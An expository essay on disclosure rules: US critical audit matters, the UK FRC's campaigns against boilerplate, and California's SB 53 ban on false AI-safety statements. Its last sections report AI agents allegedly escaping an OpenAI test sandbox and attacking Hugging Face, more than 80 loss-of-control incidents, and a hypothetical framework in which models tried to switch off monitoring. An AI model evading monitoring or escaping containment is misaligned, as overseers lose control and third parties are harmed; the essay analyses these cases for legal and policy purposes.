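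A critical audit matter is one that is hard to audit, so a serious danger to investors may not qualify. An auditor that seriously doubts a company can survive another year must say so in a separate paragraph. In 2024, only 37% of reports with this warning also contained a critical audit matter. Many of the companies without one may be small or exempt. For others, the danger may be so obvious that the auditor needs no difficult judgement to see it.

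The subjects of critical audit matters are also predictable. Ideagen found that revenue accounted for 17% of all matters in 2024, up from 12% in 2020. In finance, 81% concerned losses on loans, and in technology 41% concerned revenue. An investor can often guess the subject before opening the report, so the value has to come from what the auditor writes about it.

Counting subjects can't show whether auditors copy one another's wording, since two auditors may describe revenue at two software companies differently. PCAOB inspections provide some evidence about the text. *Critical Audit Matters* (2024), a PCAOB staff paper, lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some did not check whether they had any critical matters to report. Others left out their reasons for choosing a matter, or inaccurately described what they had done about it. An auditor who starts from a template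 could easily make that last mistake, though carelessness would also explain it.

### Whether investors use them

Evidence conflicts on whether investors use critical audit matters. The PCAOB's analysis found that investors generally don't respond to them, but 80% of investors who had looked at them said they helped to identify major risks in a company's accounts. In July 2024 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, surveyed 100 institutional investors in the US. According to the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group, 92% said they used critical audit matters when making investment decisions, and just over half wanted more detail. The 92% figure may be too high, because people tend to overstate how carefully they read and the Center has an interest in showing that audits are useful.

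Both findings could still be right. Ciesielski explained that when he already suspects a problem, he wants to see "that the auditors thought the same thing". A critical audit matter that confirms his suspicion is useful to him but gives him little reason to trade. Most critical audit matters are probably of this kind, because under AS 3101 auditors aren't expected to reveal new facts about the company.

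Investors may also read some matters as routine and others as warnings. *Standard KAMs, Canary KAMs, and Naughty KAMs* (Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg, 2025) proposes a classification along the lines of its title, based on a small sample of well-informed investors. If readers do sort matters this way, a standard paragraph about a bank's loan losses does little harm. But an auditor who describes an unusual problem in equally standard language may hide the warning.

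### Why auditors write standard text

Large audit firms have good reasons to standardise their reports. They issue hundreds a year, and a partner who writes one alone may forget a required element. PCAOB staff recommend checklists and reviewers from outside the audit team, partly to catch boilerplate. Reviewers who look for vague passages will make the text more specific, but those who look for legal risk will question any passage that differs from last year's report or from other clients' reports.

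Legal risk gives auditors much the same motive to be vague as it gives companies. If the pump maker later writes off its motors, shareholders' lawyers can compare each procedure described in the audit report with the auditor's files. A general statement such as "We evaluated the significant assumptions" is hard to disprove. AS 3101 also forbids auditors to use language that plays down their responsibility for a matter, so they can't add a disclaimer to a specific statement and may prefer to leave the statement out. British auditors face less legal risk, because a 1990 House of Lords ruling left investors with little chance of suing an auditor over a decision to buy shares. This may partly explain why their reports are fuller.

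The client's influence is harder to observe. The audit committee hires the auditor and sees a draft of its report, and an auditor that surprises its client in public may lose the work. According to Lynn's *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (2026), the Investor Advisory Group suggested in its second report that auditors choose the same subjects every year, "perhaps fearing" that an unusual one would expose what managers want to keep private. Goodman complained that critical audit matters seem to serve "the needs of management". Both are investors' suspicions, offered without evidence that a client asked an auditor to remove anything.

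Hiring an outsider to write the text solves the problem of the company's motives only if the outsider has different ones. An auditor shares at least two of the company's motives, because it depends on the company for fees and can be sued by its shareholders. The PCAOB's inspections counteract these motives, but in June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

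### When repetition is accurate

An honest auditor would repeat some critical audit matters from year to year. An insurer, for example, has to estimate claims that it may not pay for decades, and this will be as difficult next year as it was this year. One of the winning matters from 2023 concerned such estimates at Berkshire Hathaway. An auditor who replaced it with a different matter to avoid repetition would mislead investors about what is difficult to audit.

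PCAOB guidance allows a matter to recur, but the auditor has to consider the current year's facts and adapt the description as necessary. The pump maker's auditor could properly report the value of the old motors three years in a row, but the text should change each year because orders and sales would change. Repeating the subject is therefore much weaker evidence of boilerplate than repeating the description. The two are hard to tell apart when the description is a short general paragraph, because it contains nothing that could go out of date.

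Defenders of the rule can also argue that it improves audits even if nobody reads the critical audit matters. AS 3101 requires the auditor to record, for every material matter it raised with the audit committee, whether the matter was critical and why. A partner who has to sign a public account of how the team checked a forecast may check it more carefully. The company may improve its note about the motors when it learns that the auditor's report will direct investors there.

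This argument is plausible, and the finding that investors seldom respond doesn't count against it, because better audits would not necessarily move share prices when the report appears. But it holds only if auditors take the decision seriously. The PCAOB found that some firms had done nothing to identify critical matters, and those firms can't have benefited from the exercise.

### Proposals to change the American rule

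The Investor Advisory Group wants the PCAOB to require auditors to state what they found. It also wants auditors to report more matters and cover less routine subjects, such as tax. Finance executives have instead asked the PCAOB to consider whether the disclosures are useful at all, according to FEI Daily's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*.

In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether it should work on critical audit matters. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* lists the possible work, which included changes to AS 3101, research into why the number of matters keeps falling, and a look at difficult areas that the current definition may miss. The replies were divided. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, staff will again review how the requirement has worked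 before deciding whether to pursue research, guidance or a new rule. Critical audit matters are not among the PCAOB's current standard-setting or research projects, so auditors are unlikely to face a stricter rule soon.

If the PCAOB required findings only by changing "may describe" to "must describe", many auditors would probably write that the estimates were appropriate, as PwC did for Rolls-Royce. A more demanding rule could require the auditor to say where the company's estimate fell within the range the auditor considered reasonable. For the pump maker, the auditor would publish the range of likely sales alongside the forecast of 9,000 pumps. Auditors could not satisfy this rule with standard wording alone, but they would have to be allowed to publish figures that the company had not.

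## The UK Financial Reporting Council's campaigns against clutter

Since 2009 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has been trying to persuade companies to leave unnecessary text out of their annual reports. It has some legal powers over these reports, but it has relied mostly on advice, examples and criticism to reduce clutter. Clutter remained after several campaigns, and in the foreword to the FRC's *What Makes a Good Annual Report and Accounts* (December 2022), one of the FRC's directors complained that some reports were still "long and full of boilerplate text".

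### Why companies include everything

The first document in the campaigns was the FRC's *Louder than Words*, a June 2009 discussion paper. The FRC had consulted 151 people who prepare company reports and 56 who use them. Nearly all the preparers thought reports were too complex. The users were less concerned, because they could find what they wanted without reading the whole report. Many large investors were happy to receive as much information as possible and were very reluctant to give up any existing requirement. The FRC was therefore asking companies to cut text that some of their most important readers wanted to keep.

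Companies generally included whatever a regulation mentioned, whether or not it mattered to their business. The FRC compared this to stamping "May contain nuts" on every food product. Preparers gave several reasons:

- They had no time to reconsider last year's text.
- They weren't confident about what was immaterial, and deciding could take as much work as writing the disclosure.
- They wanted to avoid long debates with their auditors.
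- They followed other companies.
- They feared that a regulator would question an omission.

This list does not include shareholder lawsuits, which are much rarer in the UK than in the US. Interviews can miss motives, but the list suggests that protecting American companies from lawsuits would not by itself get rid of boilerplate.

Auditing standards added to the problem. Auditors had to report every error to management unless it was "clearly trivial", a lower threshold than materiality, and a missing disclosure counted as an error. Managers who wanted few errors to reach their audit committee could add the disclosure. The FRC's own reviewers also contributed unintentionally, because some companies added disclosures that the reviewers had only asked about. The FRC then changed its letters to explain that companies need not correct immaterial omissions.

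Notes on share-based pay, which is pay in shares or options, can be nearly as long when the cost is small as when it is large. One company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, used six pages for a cost equal to 0.66% of net income. Another used seven pages for a cost equal to 22%.

### What the FRC told companies to remove

In April 2011 the FRC's *Cutting Clutter* gave companies more practical advice. It defined clutter as immaterial disclosures and explanatory text that stays the same from year to year.

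| Part of the report | Typical clutter | What the FRC suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay | Full details of every scheme | Full details of material schemes only |
| Accounting policies | Eight or more pages, some copied from accounting standards | Changes and important choices first, the rest in an appendix |
| Governance | Official wording repeated every year | A letter from the chair about the year's challenges and decisions |
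| Principal risks | Risks common to all businesses or to an industry | Risks specific to the company |
| Social responsibility | Good works such as an insurer's football coaching | Matters that significantly affect the company's long-term success |

The FRC illustrated some of this with pages from an imaginary annual report. One of the company's four share schemes accounted for £957,000 of their £1.479 million total cost, so the sample note described that scheme fully and the others briefly. Most of the text was dummy Latin, so companies could copy the layout but not the wording.

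Repeated text can be accurate, but if a company changes one sentence of an accounting policy, readers will notice only if they closely compare two years' reports. Separating the text that stays the same from the changes solves this without losing any information. The FRC would have liked companies to put the unchanged text on a website, but the law required it in the annual report, so the FRC suggested an appendix. Companies later told the FRC that auditors were also uneasy about websites, because someone could overwrite the page.

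The FRC thought clutter resulted largely from behaviour, and it drew on research into how habits and social norms affect decisions. It told companies to appoint a single author with the power to edit the whole report, and to agree at the start how they would judge materiality. It also told them to check, before approving the report, whether new passages had made old ones unnecessary.

A company that followed this sensible advice still had to satisfy everyone else who reviewed its report. Its auditor might use a checklist that covered every possible disclosure, and the firms that advise investors how to vote might score it on each point of governance. Before *Cutting Clutter* appeared, the IR Society, which represents investor relations professionals, told the FRC it was not convinced that "further rule changes and new guidance" would produce better information, according to IR Impact's *IR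 Society warns over reporting burden* (2011).

### The Lab and Clear & Concise

The FRC also set up the Financial Reporting Lab, where companies and investors work together on better ways to report. The FRC's chief executive, Haddrill (2012), said in *Speech by Stephen Haddrill at Ernst & Young's Financial Reporting Outlook Conference* that one of the Lab's purposes was to tackle clutter. He also described a change to the UK's governance code, under which the board should ensure that the annual report as a whole is "fair, balanced and understandable".

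Boards now state in their reports that they have met this standard. The statement is almost bound to be boilerplate, since no board would admit to publishing an unfair report. However, the FRC later found that the principle had made boards more involved in preparing the report, so even a standard sentence may have had a useful effect.

The next campaign, Clear & Concise, began in June 2014 with guidance on the strategic report, according to IAS Plus' *FRC publishes practical tools to help companies achieve Clear & Concise reporting* (2015). The strategic report is the part of the annual report where a company describes its strategy, performance and main risks. In December 2015 the FRC's *Clear & Concise* update concluded that the overall quality of reporting had improved since the strategic report was introduced, based on the FRC's own review of a sample of reports and on surveys by others,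 including Deloitte. But the FRC was judging its own campaign, and the improvement may have come from the new legal duty to publish a strategic report rather than from the campaign.

### How the FRC reviews reports

The FRC reviews individual reports much as SEC staff do, choosing companies partly by risk. If it needs more information or an explanation to understand a report, it sends the company a "substantive letter". The FRC carried out 222 reviews in 2024/25, and 38% covered companies in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest listed in London, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate reporting FRC publishes annual review of corporate reporting*. Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update* (2025) attributes the drop from earlier years to the FRC doing more reviews of whole reports, which take longer.

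In September 2026, the FRC's *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026) reported that the share of reviews leading to substantive letters had fallen for the second year running. The FRC takes this as a sign of better reporting. It may be right, but the sample changes each year, and the figure is weak evidence about boilerplate. The letters most often concerned cash flow statements, financial instruments, falls in the value of assets, fair values and revenue. These are mostly technical accounting questions, which a company could answer correctly in a report full of clutter.

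The FRC publishes summaries of cases in which it questioned a board, so other companies can learn from these reviews. The reviews check whether a report meets the requirements, not whether its contents are true, according to the FRC's *CRR Case Summaries and Entity-specific Press Notices*. The FRC also publishes thematic reviews, which examine one subject or type of company and give drafters examples of good and poor reporting. One announced for 2025 covered smaller listed companies and focused on four of the accounting subjects that often lead to letters, according to Linklaters' *FRC outlines expectations for 2025/26 corporate reporting*.

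If a company refuses to correct a report that breaks the law, the FRC can ask a court to order its directors to prepare a new one. Companies usually agree to changes long before that. This power is useful against a report that leaves out something the law requires, but a court seems very unlikely to order a company to rewrite one merely because it says too much. Companies therefore have some reason to think that including everything is safer, despite the FRC's advice to cut clutter.

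### Comply or explain

The FRC writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which operates on a "comply or explain" basis. A listed company follows each of the Code's provisions or publishes its reasons for not doing so. In theory this produces little boilerplate, because a company has to write mainly about how it differs from the norm.

The FRC pointed out in *Cutting Clutter* that only 18 of the Code's 52 provisions at the time required every company to disclose something. A company that complied with the other 34 didn't have to report on them. But many companies reported on every provision, often by repeating its wording, because they felt pressure from voting advisers and analysts who scored their governance.

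Explanations can also be boilerplate. The Code says that a chair should not normally stay more than nine years after joining the board. Suppose the invented pump maker were listed in London and its chair had stayed for eleven. It could write this:

> The board believes that the chair's continued leadership is in the best interests of the company and its shareholders.

Or it could write this:

> Our chair has been on the board for eleven years, two more than the Code allows. We asked her to stay because our chief executive left in March and his successor starts in January. After so long she may be less willing to challenge managers, so another independent director now leads our review of their performance. She will retire in May 2027.

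The second version gives the reason, the risk, what the company is doing about the risk and when the arrangement will end. In its latest review of governance reporting, the FRC praised companies for covering these points.

Many companies still write explanations closer to the first version. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that the regulator's 2023 review found some departures from the Code with no explanation, others where the company said only when it would comply, and boilerplate that did not show how the departure benefited the company. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. Some explained their departures well, but the quality was inconsistent.

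The higher number isn't necessarily bad news. Smaller companies, which the FRC assessed separately for the first time, departed from the Code slightly more often, so the choice of companies may explain some of the rise. A company that admits a departure also tells readers more than one that claims full compliance by reading the Code generously.

Comply or explain depends on investors to judge the explanations, and they can vote against directors if they are dissatisfied. But an investor following hundreds of companies may not think it worth objecting when one chair stays two extra years. The FRC's legal powers of review cover the accounts, the strategic report and the directors' report, but not governance reporting in general. A company that gives a vague explanation may face only criticism of companies as a group.

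### Outcomes and internal controls

Under the 2024 version of the Code, which applies to financial years starting in 2025 or later, companies should focus their reporting on board decisions and their outcomes. "The board reviewed supply chain risk" describes only an activity and could appear in almost any annual report. A sentence that reports the outcome is much harder to copy, for example "After reviewing supply chain risk, the board paid for tests at a second motor plant, which can now supply a third of our needs."

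In its first review under the new Code, the FRC found good examples, particularly on engagement with shareholders, but too many companies still described what their boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without saying what had changed. This was the first year, and some decisions take longer to produce results.

A stricter provision applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Under Provision 29, the board should declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the year. Material controls are the most important procedures for preventing errors, fraud and other failures, including operational as well as financial ones. The board should also describe how it reviewed these controls, identify any that did not work effectively and say what it is doing about them. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will publish their first declarations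 in 2027.

If all the controls worked, a board can say so in one standard sentence, but unlike a general account of how seriously the company takes risk, that sentence can turn out to be false. Under the provision, boards have to write specific text only when there is bad news, which is when companies are least likely to volunteer it. Boards can soften the requirement, since they decide which controls are material and can explain why they have not complied. The FRC found that 92 of the 100 companies had reported preparing for Provision 29, which shows that they take it seriously but not how candid they will be.

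### Whether reports became shorter

British annual reports had been getting longer for years before the FRC started its campaign. FM magazine's *Annual reports* describes a Deloitte survey of 130 UK companies. The average report was 103 pages long in 2012, compared with about 50 in 1996, and one bank's report had 428. The average had grown by 5% since 2011, the year the FRC published *Cutting Clutter*. Nearly all the extra pages were in the narrative section, while the audited accounts stayed the same length.

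There is little sign that reports have become shorter since then. The UK government's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* cites figures on length from the Quoted Companies Alliance, which says annual reports have become "epic novels". The Alliance represents smaller listed companies and wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Page counts also include photographs and don't measure specificity. No published study appears to have tracked the specificity of British reports over the whole campaign, as Dyer and colleagues did for American 10-Ks.

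### A failed campaign or too many new requirements

The best defence of the campaign is that Parliament and regulators kept adding requirements faster than companies could cut text. In the years after *Cutting Clutter*, companies had to publish more about directors' pay, carbon emissions, how directors consider employees and other groups, and the risks of climate change. During Clear & Concise, companies told the FRC that new rules were causing the "reverse of 'concise'" and suggested that it push for one requirement to be removed for each one added.

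This probably explains much of the growth in length. But the FRC itself introduced some of the new requirements, including the viability statement, in which directors assess whether the company can survive for several years. New rules also don't explain why companies write vaguely about old subjects. For as long as the Code has existed, companies have been able to explain why their chair is staying on, and the FRC was still finding poor explanations in 2026.

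A recent change to another of the FRC's codes suggests how much requirements affect the length of reports. The Stewardship Code covers investors such as fund managers, who report on how they oversee the companies they invest in. The FRC revised it partly to reduce the burden of reporting, and FRC (2026) found that reports in the first year of the revised code were 20% shorter. The FRC cannot show as large a one-year cut from its campaigns to shorten company reports, though those are different documents by different authors.

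The campaign may have prevented reports from growing even faster, though there is no exempt group of companies for comparison. It also gave willing companies permission to cut, and the FRC's reviews include concise, informative reports by some of them. But persuasion was less likely to sway companies that were content with their boilerplate, because they risked little by keeping it. The FRC still gives similar advice, and published more guidance on materiality in July (FRC, 2026).

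### Plans to simplify reporting and replace the regulator

The UK government now wants to reduce the requirements themselves. In October 2025 it announced a programme to restore annual reports to their original purpose of giving investors and creditors concise, useful information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulation Action Plan* (2025). It published its proposals in *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), and the consultation closed on 30 November 2026.

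According to ICAEW's *Gov consults on sweeping reforms to modernise corporate reporting*, companies would no longer have to prepare a directors' report, which collects statutory information, and the strategic report would have fewer prescribed items. The government had already said it would exempt medium-sized private companies from preparing a strategic report. BCLP's *Government consultation on modernising corporate reporting* adds that information on energy use and carbon emissions would stay, but companies could choose where in the annual report to put it.

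Fewer requirements should make reports shorter, but they won't necessarily make the remaining content more specific. The American rule on workforce disclosure gave companies similar flexibility, and many used it to write in general terms or leave out unflattering figures. The British proposals would work best if the government removed items few investors use and kept the figures investors compare.

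The plan to replace the FRC has made less progress. In 2019 the government promised a stronger regulator, later called the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Ministers proposed in 2021 that it should be able to review the whole annual report and order corrections without going to court. The FRC was still the regulator in late 2026. In July, the FRC (2026) said that its chair would retire in September and that a successor would be confirmed soon. The FRC criticises vague governance explanations but still cannot order companies to improve them.

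## California's ban on false statements about AI safety, compared with securities fraud law

The FRC relies mostly on persuasion, but California can fine a large AI developer under SB 53 for a false statement about safety. The state doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, so in those respects SB 53 is stricter than securities fraud law. But a statement still has to be definite enough to be false or misleading, and developers choose the wording of their own frameworks.

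### The two prohibitions

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains SB 53's two rules against false statements. The first bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It covers any company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold, regardless of revenue. The second bars only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks.

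Neither California's ban nor securities fraud law is limited to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate either one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the ban can cover claims about a company's internal tests as well as claims about products on sale.

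The law exempts a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer's managers sincerely believed that a model was safe but had ignored a report from their own testers, they might meet the first condition and fail the second.

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers have to pay it. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

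A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, failing to report a serious incident or failing to publish a document that meets the law's requirements. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it can't use the exception to defend the breach, though it could use it to defend a statement that it had complied.

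### Point by point

The table compares SB 53 with an investor's lawsuit under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud.

| Question | SB 53 | Investor's lawsuit under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be misled? | No particular audience | Investors |
| To whom must the fact be material? | Not specified | A reasonable investor |
| What state of mind is required? | None, but good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | Scienter (intent or recklessness) |
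| Must anyone have relied on the statement or lost money? | No | Yes, both |
| Are half-truths covered? | Yes, as "misleading" statements | Yes |
| Who may sue? | The Attorney General | Investors who bought or sold the security |
| How much is at stake? | Up to $1 million per violation | Investors' losses, which can reach hundreds of millions |
| When can the plaintiff get internal documents? | Before suing, by subpoena | Usually only after a judge refuses to dismiss the case |

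The SEC's own powers, which include subpoenas and some cases based on negligence alone, are closer to California's.

Materiality is harder to define under SB 53 than under securities fraud law. Suppose an AI developer announces that outside experts tested its newest model for help with biological weapons, but doesn't mention that the experts had only one afternoon. Investors might not care if the length of the test has no effect on sales, but a public health official deciding how much to prepare for an attack probably would. The law doesn't specify whose view counts, and courts haven't yet settled the question.

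California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could cause over $1 billion in property damage. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill explains that a fall in share value doesn't count towards that sum, so shareholders' losses are clearly not the law's main concern. The fall in Facebook's share price helped to show that its omission mattered to investors, but there is no similar market price to show how much the public cares about a safety test.

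The difference in the required state of mind would matter most in a case like Facebook's, where the SEC didn't allege that the people drafting the risk factors knew about the transfer of user data. An investor would struggle to prove scienter on those facts. Under SB 53, the argument would be about whether the statement was reasonable. The developer would probably have to prove that it was, because in US law whoever relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. A developer with no procedure for telling its writers about safety incidents would have trouble doing so.

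### Silence and private records

In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone. SB 53's bans also apply only to statements, which gives developers a reason to say less. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that silence about catastrophic risk is probably safer for a company than any interview or article on the subject.

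The objection that companies will say less is fair for voluntary statements. Companies said less on earnings calls after SEC staff quoted those calls in comment letters, and AI developers might publish less research about their models' failures. But for each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Leaving out a required summary is itself a violation, so the state wouldn't have to show that the omission made another statement misleading.

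Large developers must also give the state information that the public doesn't see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the text it removed for five years. The Attorney General could later compare these records with what the company told the public.

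Differences between a company's public statements and its reports to regulators can support a securities fraud claim. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found enough of a discrepancy to let claims of falsity and scienter proceed.

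The same false safety claim could therefore break both laws if the developer has public shareholders. Google and Meta already do, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares. It submitted a second amendment to its registration statement on 10 November 2026, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Investor lawsuits may cost these companies more than SB 53 fines. Alphabet paid $350 million to settle the lawsuit over Google+, equal to 350 maximum fines under SB 53.

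### Whether a vague promise can be false

Suppose the invented developer's framework contains this sentence:

> We apply appropriate safeguards to models that could cause serious harm.

The sentence would be false if the developer applied no safeguards, and misleading if managers had privately concluded that the safeguards were inadequate. Otherwise it is almost impossible to disprove, because "appropriate" sets no standard. Pao and colleagues note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, or praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

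The developer could have written this instead:

> Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, two outside teams each spend at least three weeks trying to defeat its safeguards.

An investigator could check this against contracts and calendars.

The judge in the Cruise case made a similar distinction. Executives had called the company's cars "fully driverless" and had also said they had "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that both phrases meant the same thing. The judge disagreed, because an engineering standard defines Level 4 and the court could check the claim against that definition. Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, so they couldn't sue over that phrase.

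Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because it is less likely to be measured against a definition. They also suggest checking for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable one. Plain language here has the advantage of committing the company to less, whereas the SEC wanted it in prospectuses to help readers understand more.

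This is sensible advice for a client, and the lawyers also tell companies to record the factual basis for each claim before making it. But it shows that a ban on false statements can encourage vagueness. The effect would be weaker if developers had to use terms with agreed definitions, such as the "Level 4" that Cruise chose, but the AI industry has not yet agreed on definitions for many of its governance and transparency terms.

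### A hypothetical risk in a framework

The rule against presenting past events as hypothetical could catch some statements that are too vague to be plainly false. Suppose the framework also contains this warning:

> A future model could try to switch off our monitoring. We maintain safeguards against this.

A developer warns that its models might do something that two of them already did during tests last spring. The warning is literally true, but a reader will probably infer that no model has done it yet. Under the reasoning the SEC applied to Facebook, this is a half-truth.

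The developer could reasonably argue that a framework sets out policy for the future and that nobody reads it as a history of incidents. Companies have made the same argument about risk factors, with mixed success. The argument would not work for a transparency report, which the law requires to summarise test results. The developer could also reasonably argue that the incidents weren't material. Researchers often build artificial tests to provoke bad behaviour, and an attempt in such a test is weaker evidence of danger than one during ordinary work.

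Timing is another difficulty, because SB 53 forbids a developer to "make" a false statement. A listed company makes a new statement each time it repeats its risk factors in an annual report, but a framework can stay on a website unchanged for a year. The developer could therefore argue that it made the statement in January, before the incidents, when it was accurate. That defence should end when the developer next reviews and republishes the framework, and it wouldn't cover an employee who repeats the warning in an interview in June.

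Even if the state won, the developer could correct the sentence cheaply:

> Models have tried, and may in future try, to interfere with our monitoring.

Like the stock phrase the pump maker could use after its fire, this leaves out the useful facts: how many attempts there were, whether any succeeded and what the developer changed afterwards.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s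 new AI safety law*).

The framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

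Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

Under SB 53, the ambiguity affects OpenAI's conduct and its statements differently. If a court decided that high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI would have broken its framework, and the good-faith exception wouldn't excuse that. But its claim to have complied might still be lawful, because a company can reasonably believe in a reading that a court later rejects. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a strong reason to write them clearly. It is unclear whether judges would extend this rule to a document that the developer wrote alone, under a legal duty.

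The clarification is itself a problem because a developer must publicly justify a material change to its framework, but not an explanation of what the old version meant. A developer with an ambiguous framework can therefore test a model first and then choose the reading that the model satisfies. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this deliberately, but the law gives outsiders few ways to rule it out.

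The parties also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said that tests and its own experts' judgement showed no long-range autonomy, though it has also said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, since an earlier and less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So clearer grammar would not have settled the dispute. A claim that a model lacks long-range autonomy is very hard to disprove unless the framework specifies which test and score count.

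The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed, so the episode is weak evidence about how California will apply the law. It does show that a quite detailed framework can still leave its author room to argue about the deciding condition.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

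The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. He seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and California courts generally let the state use the "unlawful" provision to sue over breaches of other statutes. But the case is formally about consumer protection and public nuisance.

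The older laws have advantages for the state. They are not limited to catastrophic risk, so Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI's statements about testing concerned a danger on that scale. They also allow remedies besides fines, and Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The smaller penalty of $2,500 per violation may not be a disadvantage, since 400 violations would add up to $1 million, and a court might find many more if it counted each time OpenAI repeated a misleading claim to customers.

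In the complaint's introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances that it robustly monitors its models and tests them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

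The claim about sandboxes is easier to test because it depends on whether the agents could reach the internet. In an August letter that several states sent to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company's "secure and isolated" environment was not in fact secure and isolated, and that the company had failed to confirm that it was. A single escape doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier descriptions were misleading at the time, since a company can reasonably trust a system that later fails. Bonta's stronger allegation is that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI repeated its assurances during those weeks, they would be much harder to defend.

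"Robust" monitoring is closer to puffery. Bonta can argue that "robust" is a poor description because OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, but OpenAI can reply that robust doesn't mean perfect. A promise that staff would review every alert within an hour would have given both sides a specific claim to dispute.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. This resembles a half-truth, because a reader of the public reports might think they covered every incident. How misleading the reports were depends on whether OpenAI presented them as complete.

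OpenAI has so far responded only through the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General. This response doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were accurate, though OpenAI may give a fuller answer in court.

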